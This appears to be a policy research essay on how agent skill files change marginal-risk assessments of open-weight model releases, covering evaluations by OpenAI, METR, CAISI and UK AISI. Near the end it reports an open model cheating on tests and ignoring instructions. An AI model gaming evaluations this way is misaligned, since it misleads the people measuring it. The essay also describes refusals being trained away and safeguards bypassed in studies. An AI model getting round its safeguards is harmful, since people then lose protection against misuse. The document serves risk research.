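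Registries have little capacity to catch either type of file. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's skills had no stars or comments. Three automated scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Human reviewers judged a sample from another set of 276 skills, and the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the files that the reviewers considered worth flagging. The reviewers looked for any concern that called for human attention, so not all of these files were malicious.

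### Where safeguards apply

A closed model's refusals and its developer's monitoring apply only while the model is writing the skill. The saved file is ordinary text that works without the closed model, and the developer cannot recall copies. The open-weight model that reads the file may have no working safeguards.

The person who misuses a skill may never have used the closed model. Someone else could have requested the file months earlier for a legitimate reason and published it. Monitoring of the closed model would then have recorded that legitimate request but not the later misuse.

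A registry can remove a harmful file, as happened with some that Jiang and colleagues reported, but copies may remain elsewhere. New packaging standards do not add controls of their own. Agent Plugins 1.0, a format for distributing skills together with connections to outside tools, was released in August 2026 with contributors from Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) explains that the format leaves permissions, signatures and proof of origin to the software that loads the package. Such checks can protect an honest user from a malicious file, but a user who intends harm can choose software that omits them.

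How much refusals limit the supply of skill files depends on what the skills are for. Most cover ordinary work, such as editing spreadsheets or programming graphics chips, and a closed model will write them for anyone, even though these skills can make an open-weight model generally more capable.

Some general skills have both good and bad uses. A procedure for finding weaknesses in software can help the software's owner fix them or help an intruder exploit them. The developer can consider the request, the level of detail and what it knows about the account holder, but it cannot know who will eventually use the file. A stricter policy would keep some files from attackers but would also turn away many defenders. Jiang and colleagues' categories do not capture this problem well because they are based on a skill's intended use, which can be entirely legitimate even when the skill is dual-use.

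A closed model should refuse to write certain skill files for the general public, such as instructions for making mass-casualty weapons. Refusing reliably can keep the model from adding to the supply of such files. The value of refusing also depends on whether a human expert or an open-weight model could write an equally good file. An open-weight model is less likely to write one when no program can score its attempts.

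### Licences and terms of use

Developers' terms restrict some uses of a closed model's output, but the restrictions do not clearly cover skill files. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with its own. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product or service, including by training competing models. A skill for editing spreadsheets is not a model and is not used to train one, so OpenAI's wording probably does not cover it. Anthropic's broader wording might apply to a company that sells a rival agent built on an open-weight model and skills written by Claude. It is much less likely to apply to someone who uses such a skill for their own work.

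A developer's terms of use are contracts with its customers. A person who downloads a skill from a public repository may have no such contract, and the file may not show which model wrote it. The terms can deter an established company that has an account to lose, but they offer little protection against an anonymous user.

Many of the skills in Anthropic's public collection use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and use them with any model. Its skills for Word, PDF, PowerPoint and Excel files are public to read but have more restrictive terms. In other collections, the licence is often unclear. Optional fields such as the licence appear in only 3% to 16% of the skills that Gao and colleagues examined, though a licence may be present elsewhere in the repository. Enough skills have permissive licences to build a large collection lawfully. Liu and colleagues accepted only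 skills under Apache 2.0 or the similarly permissive MIT licence and still had 34,198.

### Private collections

Counts of public skills leave out those that companies, research groups and individuals do not publish. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January and notes that its count excludes private repositories, files that people share directly and skills deployed within companies.

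This missing part could be large, judging by public software projects. Gao and colleagues examined 23,199 skills in 5,876 such projects. They could trace only 16% to skills.sh, found no match there for 76%, and lacked the information needed to check the rest. Developers apparently write most skills for their own projects, and companies with private code probably do the same.

The owner of a private collection can write files for the exact tasks at hand, test them on the open-weight model that will use them and tell the model which one to open. This avoids most of the losses that Liu and colleagues measured. It need not be expensive, since OpenSkill cost roughly $21 per task. A few dozen such files could help more with a specialised job than two million public ones, and outsiders could not download or test them.

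## How skills change the marginal-risk calculation

A new open-weight model adds little risk if people can already do the same harm with existing models. Skill files can improve both the new model and the existing ones, so tests without skills may understate or overstate the risk the release adds. The direction of the error depends on which model gains more and on how capable a model must be to be useful for harm.

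### The six steps of the framework

The marginal-risk argument rests on a six-step framework that Kapoor and colleagues adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An assessor applies it to one kind of misuse at a time. One of their worked examples is the automated search for weaknesses in software:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states would use a model to find weaknesses they can exploit.
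2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, and free toolkits such as Metasploit.
3. Describe the existing defences. Software owners can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report weaknesses, and layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded with one. A developer can monitor a closed model more easily, but it can't reliably tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
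5. Consider how easily new defences could offset the added risk. Language models help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The example assumes that defenders keep their access to the best tools and that better models do not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that open models added little cybersecurity risk. They found the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to a particular person and many such models ran on a phone. The cybersecurity finding is now dated. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed an entire 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The paper's steps for assessing marginal risk still apply.

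Skill files affect most parts of the marginal-risk calculation. The existing risk includes whatever current models can do with current skills, and a fair comparison gives the new model and the older ones the same access to skills. Defenders can use the files too, but the files weaken the protection gained by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this filtering one of the most durable protections for an open-weight model. They note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied while it is running, and a skill file is a convenient way to supply it.

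*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also offers support for including skills in a risk assessment. The paper, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, takes the whole AI system, including its tools and surrounding software, as the object of assessment. It also reports no consensus on the best current methods of risk modelling.

### Adding skills to the formula

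Let B be the models people already have, N the new release and S the skill collection available to everyone. R is the total risk. Without skills, the marginal risk of the release is

MR₀ = R(B + N) − R(B),

and with skills it is

MR₁ = R(B + N, S) − R(B, S).

Subtracting one from the other shows what skills do to the result:

MR₁ − MR₀ = [R(B + N, S) − R(B + N)] − [R(B, S) − R(B)].

Skills raise the marginal risk of releasing a new model only if they add more risk when the model is available than when it is not.

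To connect this with test results, suppose that people who intend harm use the most capable model they can get, and that risk is proportional to how well that model performs. Let b₀ and b₁ be the best existing model's pass rates without and with skills, and n₀ and n₁ the new model's. Then, for some constant k,

MR₀ = k × max(n₀ − b₀, 0) and MR₁ = k × max(n₁ − b₁, 0).

If the new model leads in both conditions, the change in marginal risk is

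MR₁ − MR₀ = k × [(n₁ − n₀) − (b₁ − b₀)],

which is positive if skills help the new model more than the best existing one. If the new model trails without skills, it has no marginal risk to begin with. Skills then create some only if its extra gain is larger than its deficit. GLM 5.1 scored 0.7 points below Kimi K2.6 on SkillsBench without skills and 4.4 points above it with them. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how a model that seemed to add nothing could turn out to add something.

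Marginal risk has to be measured as a difference, not a ratio. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the same percentage increase adds many more deaths when the cause is common, such as heart attacks, than when it is rare, such as shark attacks.

For this purpose, the best existing model is the best one that a person could use for the harmful task. The leading closed model may score much higher than any open one but refuse the request, or its developer may block the account. Counting its full score in b would make almost every open release look harmless. Leaving closed models out entirely would also be wrong, because their safeguards sometimes fail, as Kapoor and colleagues emphasise. The right value of b lies between the best open model's score and the best closed model's, depending on how well the safeguards work.

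Skill collections complicate the formula in one more way. Authors get the most dependable results by revising a file on the model that will use it, so some files will exist only because someone released N. If S′ stands for these files, the marginal risk becomes

R(B + N, S + S′) − R(B, S).

An assessor who uses a ready-made collection for both models leaves S′ out and may therefore underestimate what the release adds.

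### Three cases with a danger threshold

Risk may also jump at a certain level of capability instead of rising in proportion to it. Suppose that a model becomes useful for some harmful project once it can complete 60% of the tasks involved, and that total risk rises from 2 units a year to 20 once any available model reaches that level. These numbers are invented.

| Case | Existing model, without → with skills | New model, without → with skills | Marginal risk without skills | Marginal risk with skills | Total risk with the release and skills |
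|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains below the threshold | 30% → 45% | 40% → 55% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the new model crosses | 40% → 55% | 50% → 65% | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Both models cross | 50% → 70% | 65% → 80% | 18 | 0 | 20 |

When both models gain equally from skills and stay below the threshold, skills don't change the marginal risk. In the case where only the new model crosses the threshold, the gains are also equal, at 15 points each. But a test without skills would show no marginal risk, while a test with skills would show that the release raises total risk tenfold. When there is a threshold, the assessor therefore needs to know how close each model is to it, as well as which model gains more.

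When both models cross the threshold, the tests differ in the opposite direction. The release appears to add 18 units when tested without skills, but adds nothing when tested with them, because the existing model is already over the threshold. The total risk is still as high as when only the new model crosses.

It is also hard to say what caused the increase when both models cross. Either the new model or the skills alone would have raised the risk from 2 to 20, so each adds nothing once the other is present, even though together they add 18 units. Developers and skill authors could each correctly claim that their own contribution made no difference. When only the new model crosses, the increase can be counted twice, because neither the release nor the skills would raise the risk alone, but each adds 18 units once the other is present.

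A real threshold would be less sharp, so the marginal risk when both models cross it would be small instead of exactly zero. A new model can also add risk by being cheaper, even if it is no more capable. In July 2026, UK AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run of its simulated attacks at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as the other two, but someone on a small budget could afford many more attempts with it.

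Li and colleagues' results for two models from the Chinese developer MiniMax provide a harmless example. Skills raised M2.7's pass rate on SkillsBench from 18.1% to 34.9% and that of the stronger M3 from 29.7% to 53.0%. M3's lead therefore grew from 11.6 to 18.1 percentage points. If M2.7 were the best existing model and risk were proportional to the pass rate, skills would make M3's marginal risk about 1.6 times as large.

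The same scores can produce any of the three cases, depending on where the danger threshold is set. At 25%, only M3 would reach the threshold without skills, but both models would reach it with skills, so skills would eliminate M3's marginal risk. At 40%, neither model would reach it without skills and only M3 would reach it with skills, so skills would create the marginal risk. At 60%, neither model would reach it with or without skills.

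The calculation also depends on the choice of M2.7 as the existing model. GLM 5.1 beat M3 by 3.0 points without skills and by 5.4 with them. If people already had GLM 5.1, M3 would add nothing by this measure, with or without skills.

### How skills affect the case for a release

Skills can weaken the case against releasing a model. M2.7 with skills beat M3 without them by 5.2 points. If M3 were withheld because of its unaided score, people could still get that level of performance from the older model with the right files. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal if a new model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Withholding a model also has drawbacks, but the framework of Kapoor and colleagues does not include weighing them against the risk.

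The argument holds only if people can get the skill files and the files work on the older model. It must also account for what the new model can do with the same files. M3 with skills still scores 18.1 points higher than M2.7 with skills, so the older model catching up with M3's unaided score does not show that M3 adds nothing.

Skills can similarly weaken the case for a release, because a model may be closer to the closed frontier than it seems. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, and simplified evaluation for those well below it. An assessor who ranks models without skills might therefore give only a simplified evaluation to a model that, with good skill files, would pass a dangerous threshold that no other freely usable model reaches.

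The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a rating can depend on this untested assumption. The developers tested Beam on 50 security exercises and rated its cyber risk "Limited", which means, among other things, that it does not materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models. They acknowledge that a stronger harness would probably raise Beam's scores. The comparison might still hold if the other models' scores rose equally, but if Beam gained more, the rating could be too low.

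An assessor cannot safely assume that skills improve every model equally. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard of AI agents, where the same model often ran with more than one scaffold, their term for the software around a model together with any skill documents. On one benchmark, changing the scaffold improved some models and made others worse, and on most benchmarks it substantially changed the ranking. Their data do not separate the effect of skill documents from that of the rest of the scaffold. Still, the finding means that the best existing model without skills may not be the best one with them, so an assessor would need to test several.

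### The choice of baseline

A marginal risk of zero does not show whether the total risk is acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two comparisons that developers often conflate. A pre-AI baseline is the risk without modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline includes the risk from the most dangerous models already available. In the invented case where both models cross the threshold, the post-AI baseline gives a marginal risk of 0. If the 2 units are the risk without AI, the pre-AI baseline gives a marginal risk of 18.

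Assessments of marginal risk use different baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without any language models, while OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares its open model with open and closed models that people could already use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry.

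*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It rejects making an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the previous one. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that safety standards could erode suddenly if one company lowers its precautions and many others follow.

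Skill files make this problem worse because they raise the post-AI baseline without any new model release. Suppose a developer releases any model that is no more dangerous than the best existing one with current skills. As skills improve, this rule permits increasingly dangerous models, so the developer can follow it consistently and still reach a level of risk that it would have rejected a year earlier.

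There is also a moral objection. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives, and that developers should coordinate to avoid building models with unacceptable risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a related problem in which companies that count the models they expect from competitors as part of the baseline may each behave recklessly because they expect the others to.

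The marginal figure is still useful despite these objections. When both models cross the threshold, withholding the new one leaves the risk at 20 units, so defences or the removal of the most dangerous skill files would probably do more good. A developer can use the post-AI baseline to judge whether withholding a particular model would help, but not whether the overall level of risk is tolerable. A developer who relies on it alone may therefore never find a release worth stopping.

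### Skills that improve after the release

The collection of skill files keeps growing after an open-weight model's release, and nobody can recall the weights. Users who test new files can keep the old version whenever a revision makes the model worse, so the best result they can get from the same weights stays the same or improves over time.

If Sₜ is the collection available t months after the release, the marginal risk at that point is

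MR(t) = R(B + N, Sₜ) − R(B, Sₜ).

Suppose again that the dangerous level is 60%. With the skills available on release day, the new model scores 50% and the best existing model 40%, and better skill files add one point a month to both. An assessor on release day would find no marginal risk because both models score below 60%. The new model crosses the threshold after 10 months and the existing model after 20. During the 10 months in between, the release adds 18 units a year, or 15 units in total. After that, its marginal risk is zero because the existing model is just as usable for the harmful project.

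In this example, the two models always gain equally, and the release matters because it brings the danger forward. If another developer released an open model in month 14 that was already above the threshold, the first release would have advanced the danger by only four months and added 6 units. Better defences could reduce that figure further, since ten months may be enough to fix many of the weaknesses an attacker would exploit.

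UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to strengthen their systems before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. It estimates this lag at four to seven months for cybersecurity, measured to the release of a comparable open-weight model. Skill files written by a new closed model could shorten the time to prepare if they let people get much of the same result from open-weight models they had already downloaded.

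Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a leaked scaffold could significantly improve many models if it works well with any of them, while a scaffold tailored to one model would be less useful to others. Publishing a general skill collection could have a similar effect without a leak. Because it can improve existing models as well as the new one, it may increase total risk by more than the marginal risk of any single release.

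Evaluators have more evidence about letting a model work for longer, which is another way to get more out of fixed weights. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from UK AISI, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used during the attempt, with no plateau in the range tested. In related work on token budgets, AISI could not determine precisely how much of the performance came from the model and how much from the scaffold. These results do not measure skill files, but they show that a model's score at release depends on the resources used in the test as well as on the weights.

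Skill files can improve a model only up to a limit, because written instructions seldom enable a model to carry out a step it lacks the ability to do. Once a stronger open model is available, the older one adds little to the total risk. How long a release matters therefore depends on whether its skill files improve faster than better open models appear.

Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever its training, release mode, or tool-use and agent capabilities change materially. The developer of a closed model could respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. If an open-weight model is found to be unacceptably dangerous after release, their framework leaves only responses by the wider ecosystem, such as better defences. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every measure taken before release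 is more important because the release is irreversible.

### Gains on security and science tasks

Skills have helped on tasks in two fields that matter for misuse, cybersecurity and natural science. On SkillsBench, they helped most in natural science and more than average in cybersecurity, though these results are based on only 14 natural science tasks and seven cybersecurity tasks. Yan and colleagues also report results by field for OpenSkill, in which a closed model researches and writes the skill files itself.

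| Study and model | Field | No skills (%) | OpenSkill files (%) | Human-written skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 18 configurations | Cybersecurity | 29.5 | n/a | 48.4 |
| Li and colleagues, 18 configurations | Natural science | 42.0 | n/a | 70.8 |
| Yan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Cybersecurity | 17.8 | 44.1 | 55.0 |
| Yan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Science | 25.6 | 35.0 | 46.7 |
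| Yan and colleagues, GPT 5.2 | Cybersecurity | 25.0 | 52.5 | 42.5 |
| Yan and colleagues, GPT 5.2 | Science | 30.4 | 48.6 | 48.3 |

OpenSkill added 26.3 points in cybersecurity for Claude and 27.5 for GPT 5.2, which did better with OpenSkill's files than with human-written ones. The gains in science were smaller. Another automatic method, Skill∞, produced no gain in cybersecurity in its main experiment, so the result seems to depend heavily on the method, the model or the few cybersecurity tasks tested.

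None of these figures shows how skills affect marginal risk. The formula requires the gains of a new open-weight model and of the best existing alternative on the same tasks, and neither study reports results by field for such a pair. Both models in the OpenSkill results are closed, as are most in Li and colleagues' averages.

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from hacking skills. It reanalysed 180 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 15 capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model attempted each challenge three times at each of four levels of written guidance. It solved 35 of 45 attempts (77.8%) with only descriptions of its tools and 39 of 45 (86.7%) with the fullest guidance.

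The difference of 8.9 points could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −6.8 to 24.6 points, which includes both no effect and the 18.9 points that Li and colleagues found in cybersecurity. Unlike with ordinary skills, the model received all the guidance at the start instead of opening files when it needed them. On one type of challenge, the model succeeded in one of three attempts with the fullest guidance and in two with a shorter set, apparently because the additional advice steered it towards an unsuitable technique.

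Chacko and colleagues suggest that written procedure matters less when the environment gives fast, precise feedback. In these challenges, the tools returned structured results and an attempt to break in succeeded or failed within seconds, so the model could correct its mistakes. They acknowledge that the model may instead have had little room to improve, since it already succeeded in 78% of attempts. Harder challenges would help distinguish the two explanations.

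If skill files help more when feedback is slow, they could make more difference in laboratory work, where a mistake may not become apparent for days, than in hacking. But slow feedback also makes the files harder to test and revise, so those that would help most may be the least reliable.

UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 comes closer to measuring the marginal risk of an open release, though it tested the models without skills. It compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, six steps short of Kimi K3.

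Kimi K3 was a clear advance over other open-weight models, but not over the best closed models. Those models gained full control over what code the target ran in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. However, the evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which most attackers cannot do. The assessment does not compare results with and without skill files, so it does not show whether good files would let GLM-5.2 catch up with Kimi K3 or put Kimi K3 further ahead.

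### Why task gains are weak evidence of harm

Many of the tasks behind these gains are not harmful. One of the largest improvements in SkillsBench was on a defensive task, intrusion detection, where skills raised the average pass rate from zero to 81.5%. In science, the tasks that benefited most included laboratory data analysis, hydrology and geoscience. Better analysis of experimental data is weak evidence that skills would help someone carry out a dangerous experiment.

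Exercises in attacking systems are closer to misuse but still leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that its challenges are isolated from the internet and end when the model retrieves a planted piece of text. They do not require the model to stay undetected or to attack well-defended targets. UK AISI's simulated network also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

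A serious attack also has many steps, so a skill file's gain on separate tasks can overstate or understate its effect on the whole attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and the attacker must complete all of them. If a skill file raises the chance of completing each step from 90% to 95%, the chance of completing the attack roughly triples, from about 12% to 36%.

Now suppose the attack also requires a material that the attacker has only a 1% chance of obtaining. The skill then raises the overall chance of success from 0.12% to 0.36%, an increase of only 0.24 percentage points. Such obstacles may matter a great deal for biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information might not be a major barrier there, and that stronger interventions may be possible at later stages.

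*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* offers one way to account for the other steps. It divides a harmful scenario into parameters and uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate what each would be if no one used language models. The assessor then estimates how much risk language models add. To include skills, an assessor could estimate the parameters for the existing models and the new one, each with and without the same skill files. A benchmark gain would inform only the parameters that relate to tasks like those tested, and the rest would still depend largely on expert judgement.

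## What current assessments give the open model

Evaluators already give open-weight models tools, allow long runs and sometimes train the models further. But neither OpenAI's study of its own open model nor any of four government assessments published between May and July 2026 mentions skill files. OpenAI's study doesn't mention them because it came out in August 2025, two months before Anthropic introduced the format. By the time of the government assessments, public collections held more than a million skills.

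### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before 2025, developers of open-weight models mostly estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* objects that refusal rates describe only the released version, and that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore trained away the refusals of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, and tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

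The study assumes an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train an existing model further but not build a comparable one from scratch. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs the trainer wants. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought the refusal rate close to 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

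For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had its closed model o3 insert errors. For hacking, it gave the model a browser, a terminal and standard security software, trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and blocked websites that published solutions.

The biology training raised scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests. The trained model did about as well as o3 on these and scored 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

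After the hacking training, scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The model did not use its browser 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. OpenAI also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful runs, letting it attempt a challenge repeatedly, and using a scaffold in which it proposed several next steps and chose the best. None of these added more than four points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

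The closest thing to a skill file in the study is a set of hints from OpenAI, without which every model scored 0% in five simulated networks. Hints for a particular exercise may reveal part of its solution, so they probably helped more than a general procedure would. Still, the study traces most of the hacking failures to the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. Written instructions might correct some of these weaknesses but would not correct all of them, because the model also made poor use of the hints.

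### How OpenAI treated the comparison models

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. On most biology tests, at least one of the three already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. The trained version was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but by small margins on most tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

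The three rivals received no extra training and mostly no comparable tools. OpenAI acknowledges that it is therefore "underestimating their true worst-case capabilities". It made one partial correction by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing. As the closed model in the biology comparison, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by getting around the safeguards.

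The unequal treatment makes the main conclusion more cautious, because gpt-oss would have had a smaller lead, or none, if the other models had been better equipped. It does not make the estimates of absolute risk more cautious, since every open model in the comparison may be more dangerous than its score suggests.

The study also lists its simple scaffold as a limitation. It cites earlier work in which agents performed better when the software tracked their progress and delegated tasks to other agents, and it suggests that specialised security software could also help. OpenAI thus put a lot of effort into changing the weights and comparatively little into the kind of outside help that a skill file provides.

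### What METR asked OpenAI to change

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

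METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. Four of the six concerned elicitation:

- Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols.
- Show how scores change as the model gets more computing power during the test.
- State what computing power, expertise and data the assumed attacker has.
- Report refusal rates before and after the training, so that readers can distinguish refusal from inability.

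The other two were to check the reliability of ProtocolQA and to publish clear criteria for calling a model "High". ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline.

METR counts five of the urgent recommendations as implemented and the one on criteria as partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain its reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close the trained gpt-oss came to the threshold, or how much improvement from a better harness or a good skill file would have pushed it over. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight.

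OpenAI did not ask METR to consider what would happen if someone with more resources than the assumed attacker improved the model and shared the result. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and releases the new weights. This limit on the review is especially relevant to skill files because a skill author can do something similar at far lower cost.

### Government tests of the 2026 releases

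Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025 and found tests of deliberate tampering only for gpt-oss. The paper notes that developers may have run tests without reporting them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai reported no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards for GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026.

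Much of the public evidence on the 2026 releases therefore comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI. The table compares the help the tested models received in these assessments and in OpenAI's study.

| Assessment | Harness and tools | Attempts and limits | Fine-tuning | Skill files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Browser; terminal and security software for hacking | Repeated attempts and several ways of choosing among answers | Refusals removed, then training in biology and hacking | Not mentioned |
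| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Standard ReAct agent | 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Standard ReAct agent, adjusted for one benchmark | 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens, or 300 messages | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not specified | Five attempts at 2.5 million tokens on short tasks; ten at 100 million on a simulated network | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
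| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Not specified | Ten attempts at 100 million tokens on a simulated network | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. CAISI used the version built into Inspect, an open-source testing framework, with the settings DeepSeek recommended for its model. It controlled the harness and token budgets across its benchmarks to keep results comparable. This is good for ranking models, but a determined user would look for the harness and instructions that suit one model best. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, tend to be lower than other evaluators' and suggests the system prompt, scaffold and token budget as likely reasons.

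CAISI's mathematics tests show that a few lines of text can affect a model's scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The prompt contains no mathematics, but scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI was willing to use the developer's instructions where they were available, but it did not look for procedures written by anyone else.

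A skill file would have used little of the token budget. CAISI counts each output token in full and each unique input token at 23%, and adds 2% for every input token each time the model receives it. A typical SKILL.md of 1,200 tokens would therefore use 276 weighted tokens once, plus 24 on every turn it stays in context. Over 300 turns, the total would be about 7,500, less than 1% of a million-token budget.

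CAISI also did not remove the safeguards trained into GLM-5.2, although it notes that people who host the model can. Leaving them in probably made little difference to the hacking results, because the model refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. For biology, CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence of how much the model could help with a biological weapon.

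UK AISI gave each model far more tokens for its simulated network attack. On its short tasks, the only extra help it gave was to repeat a few that DeepSeek V4 Pro had refused. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from a lack of hacking ability or from difficulty sustaining a long plan. A skill file would be more likely to help with the second problem, so repeating the test with a good file could have given some evidence about the cause.

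UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights. The way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. Evaluators may be unable to fine-tune a model before its release. Skill files do not require access to the weights, so they are one of the few improvements by later users that evaluators could try at this stage.

### More from the same base model

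Assessment results can become outdated quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, less than a month after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement comes from post-training, the further training that follows the initial learning from large amounts of text. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai writes that cyber capability developed faster than the company expected.

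CAISI's July figures, from a standard assessment at release, were therefore far below what the same base could support after more training. Few attackers have Z.ai's expertise and computing power, so the comparison does not show what an ordinary user could have got out of GLM-5.2. It also concerns training, and nobody has published a similar before-and-after test with skill files.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, present the release as an example of staged access, with vetted security partners testing the model first.

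The outside assessments that followed the release of the weights were less reassuring. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights became available for download. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They also found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, a capability Anthropic had first announced in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier.

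The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions and, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), cheated. Cheating can inflate a score, while a poor harness lowers it, so evaluators need to read the logs as well as count successes.

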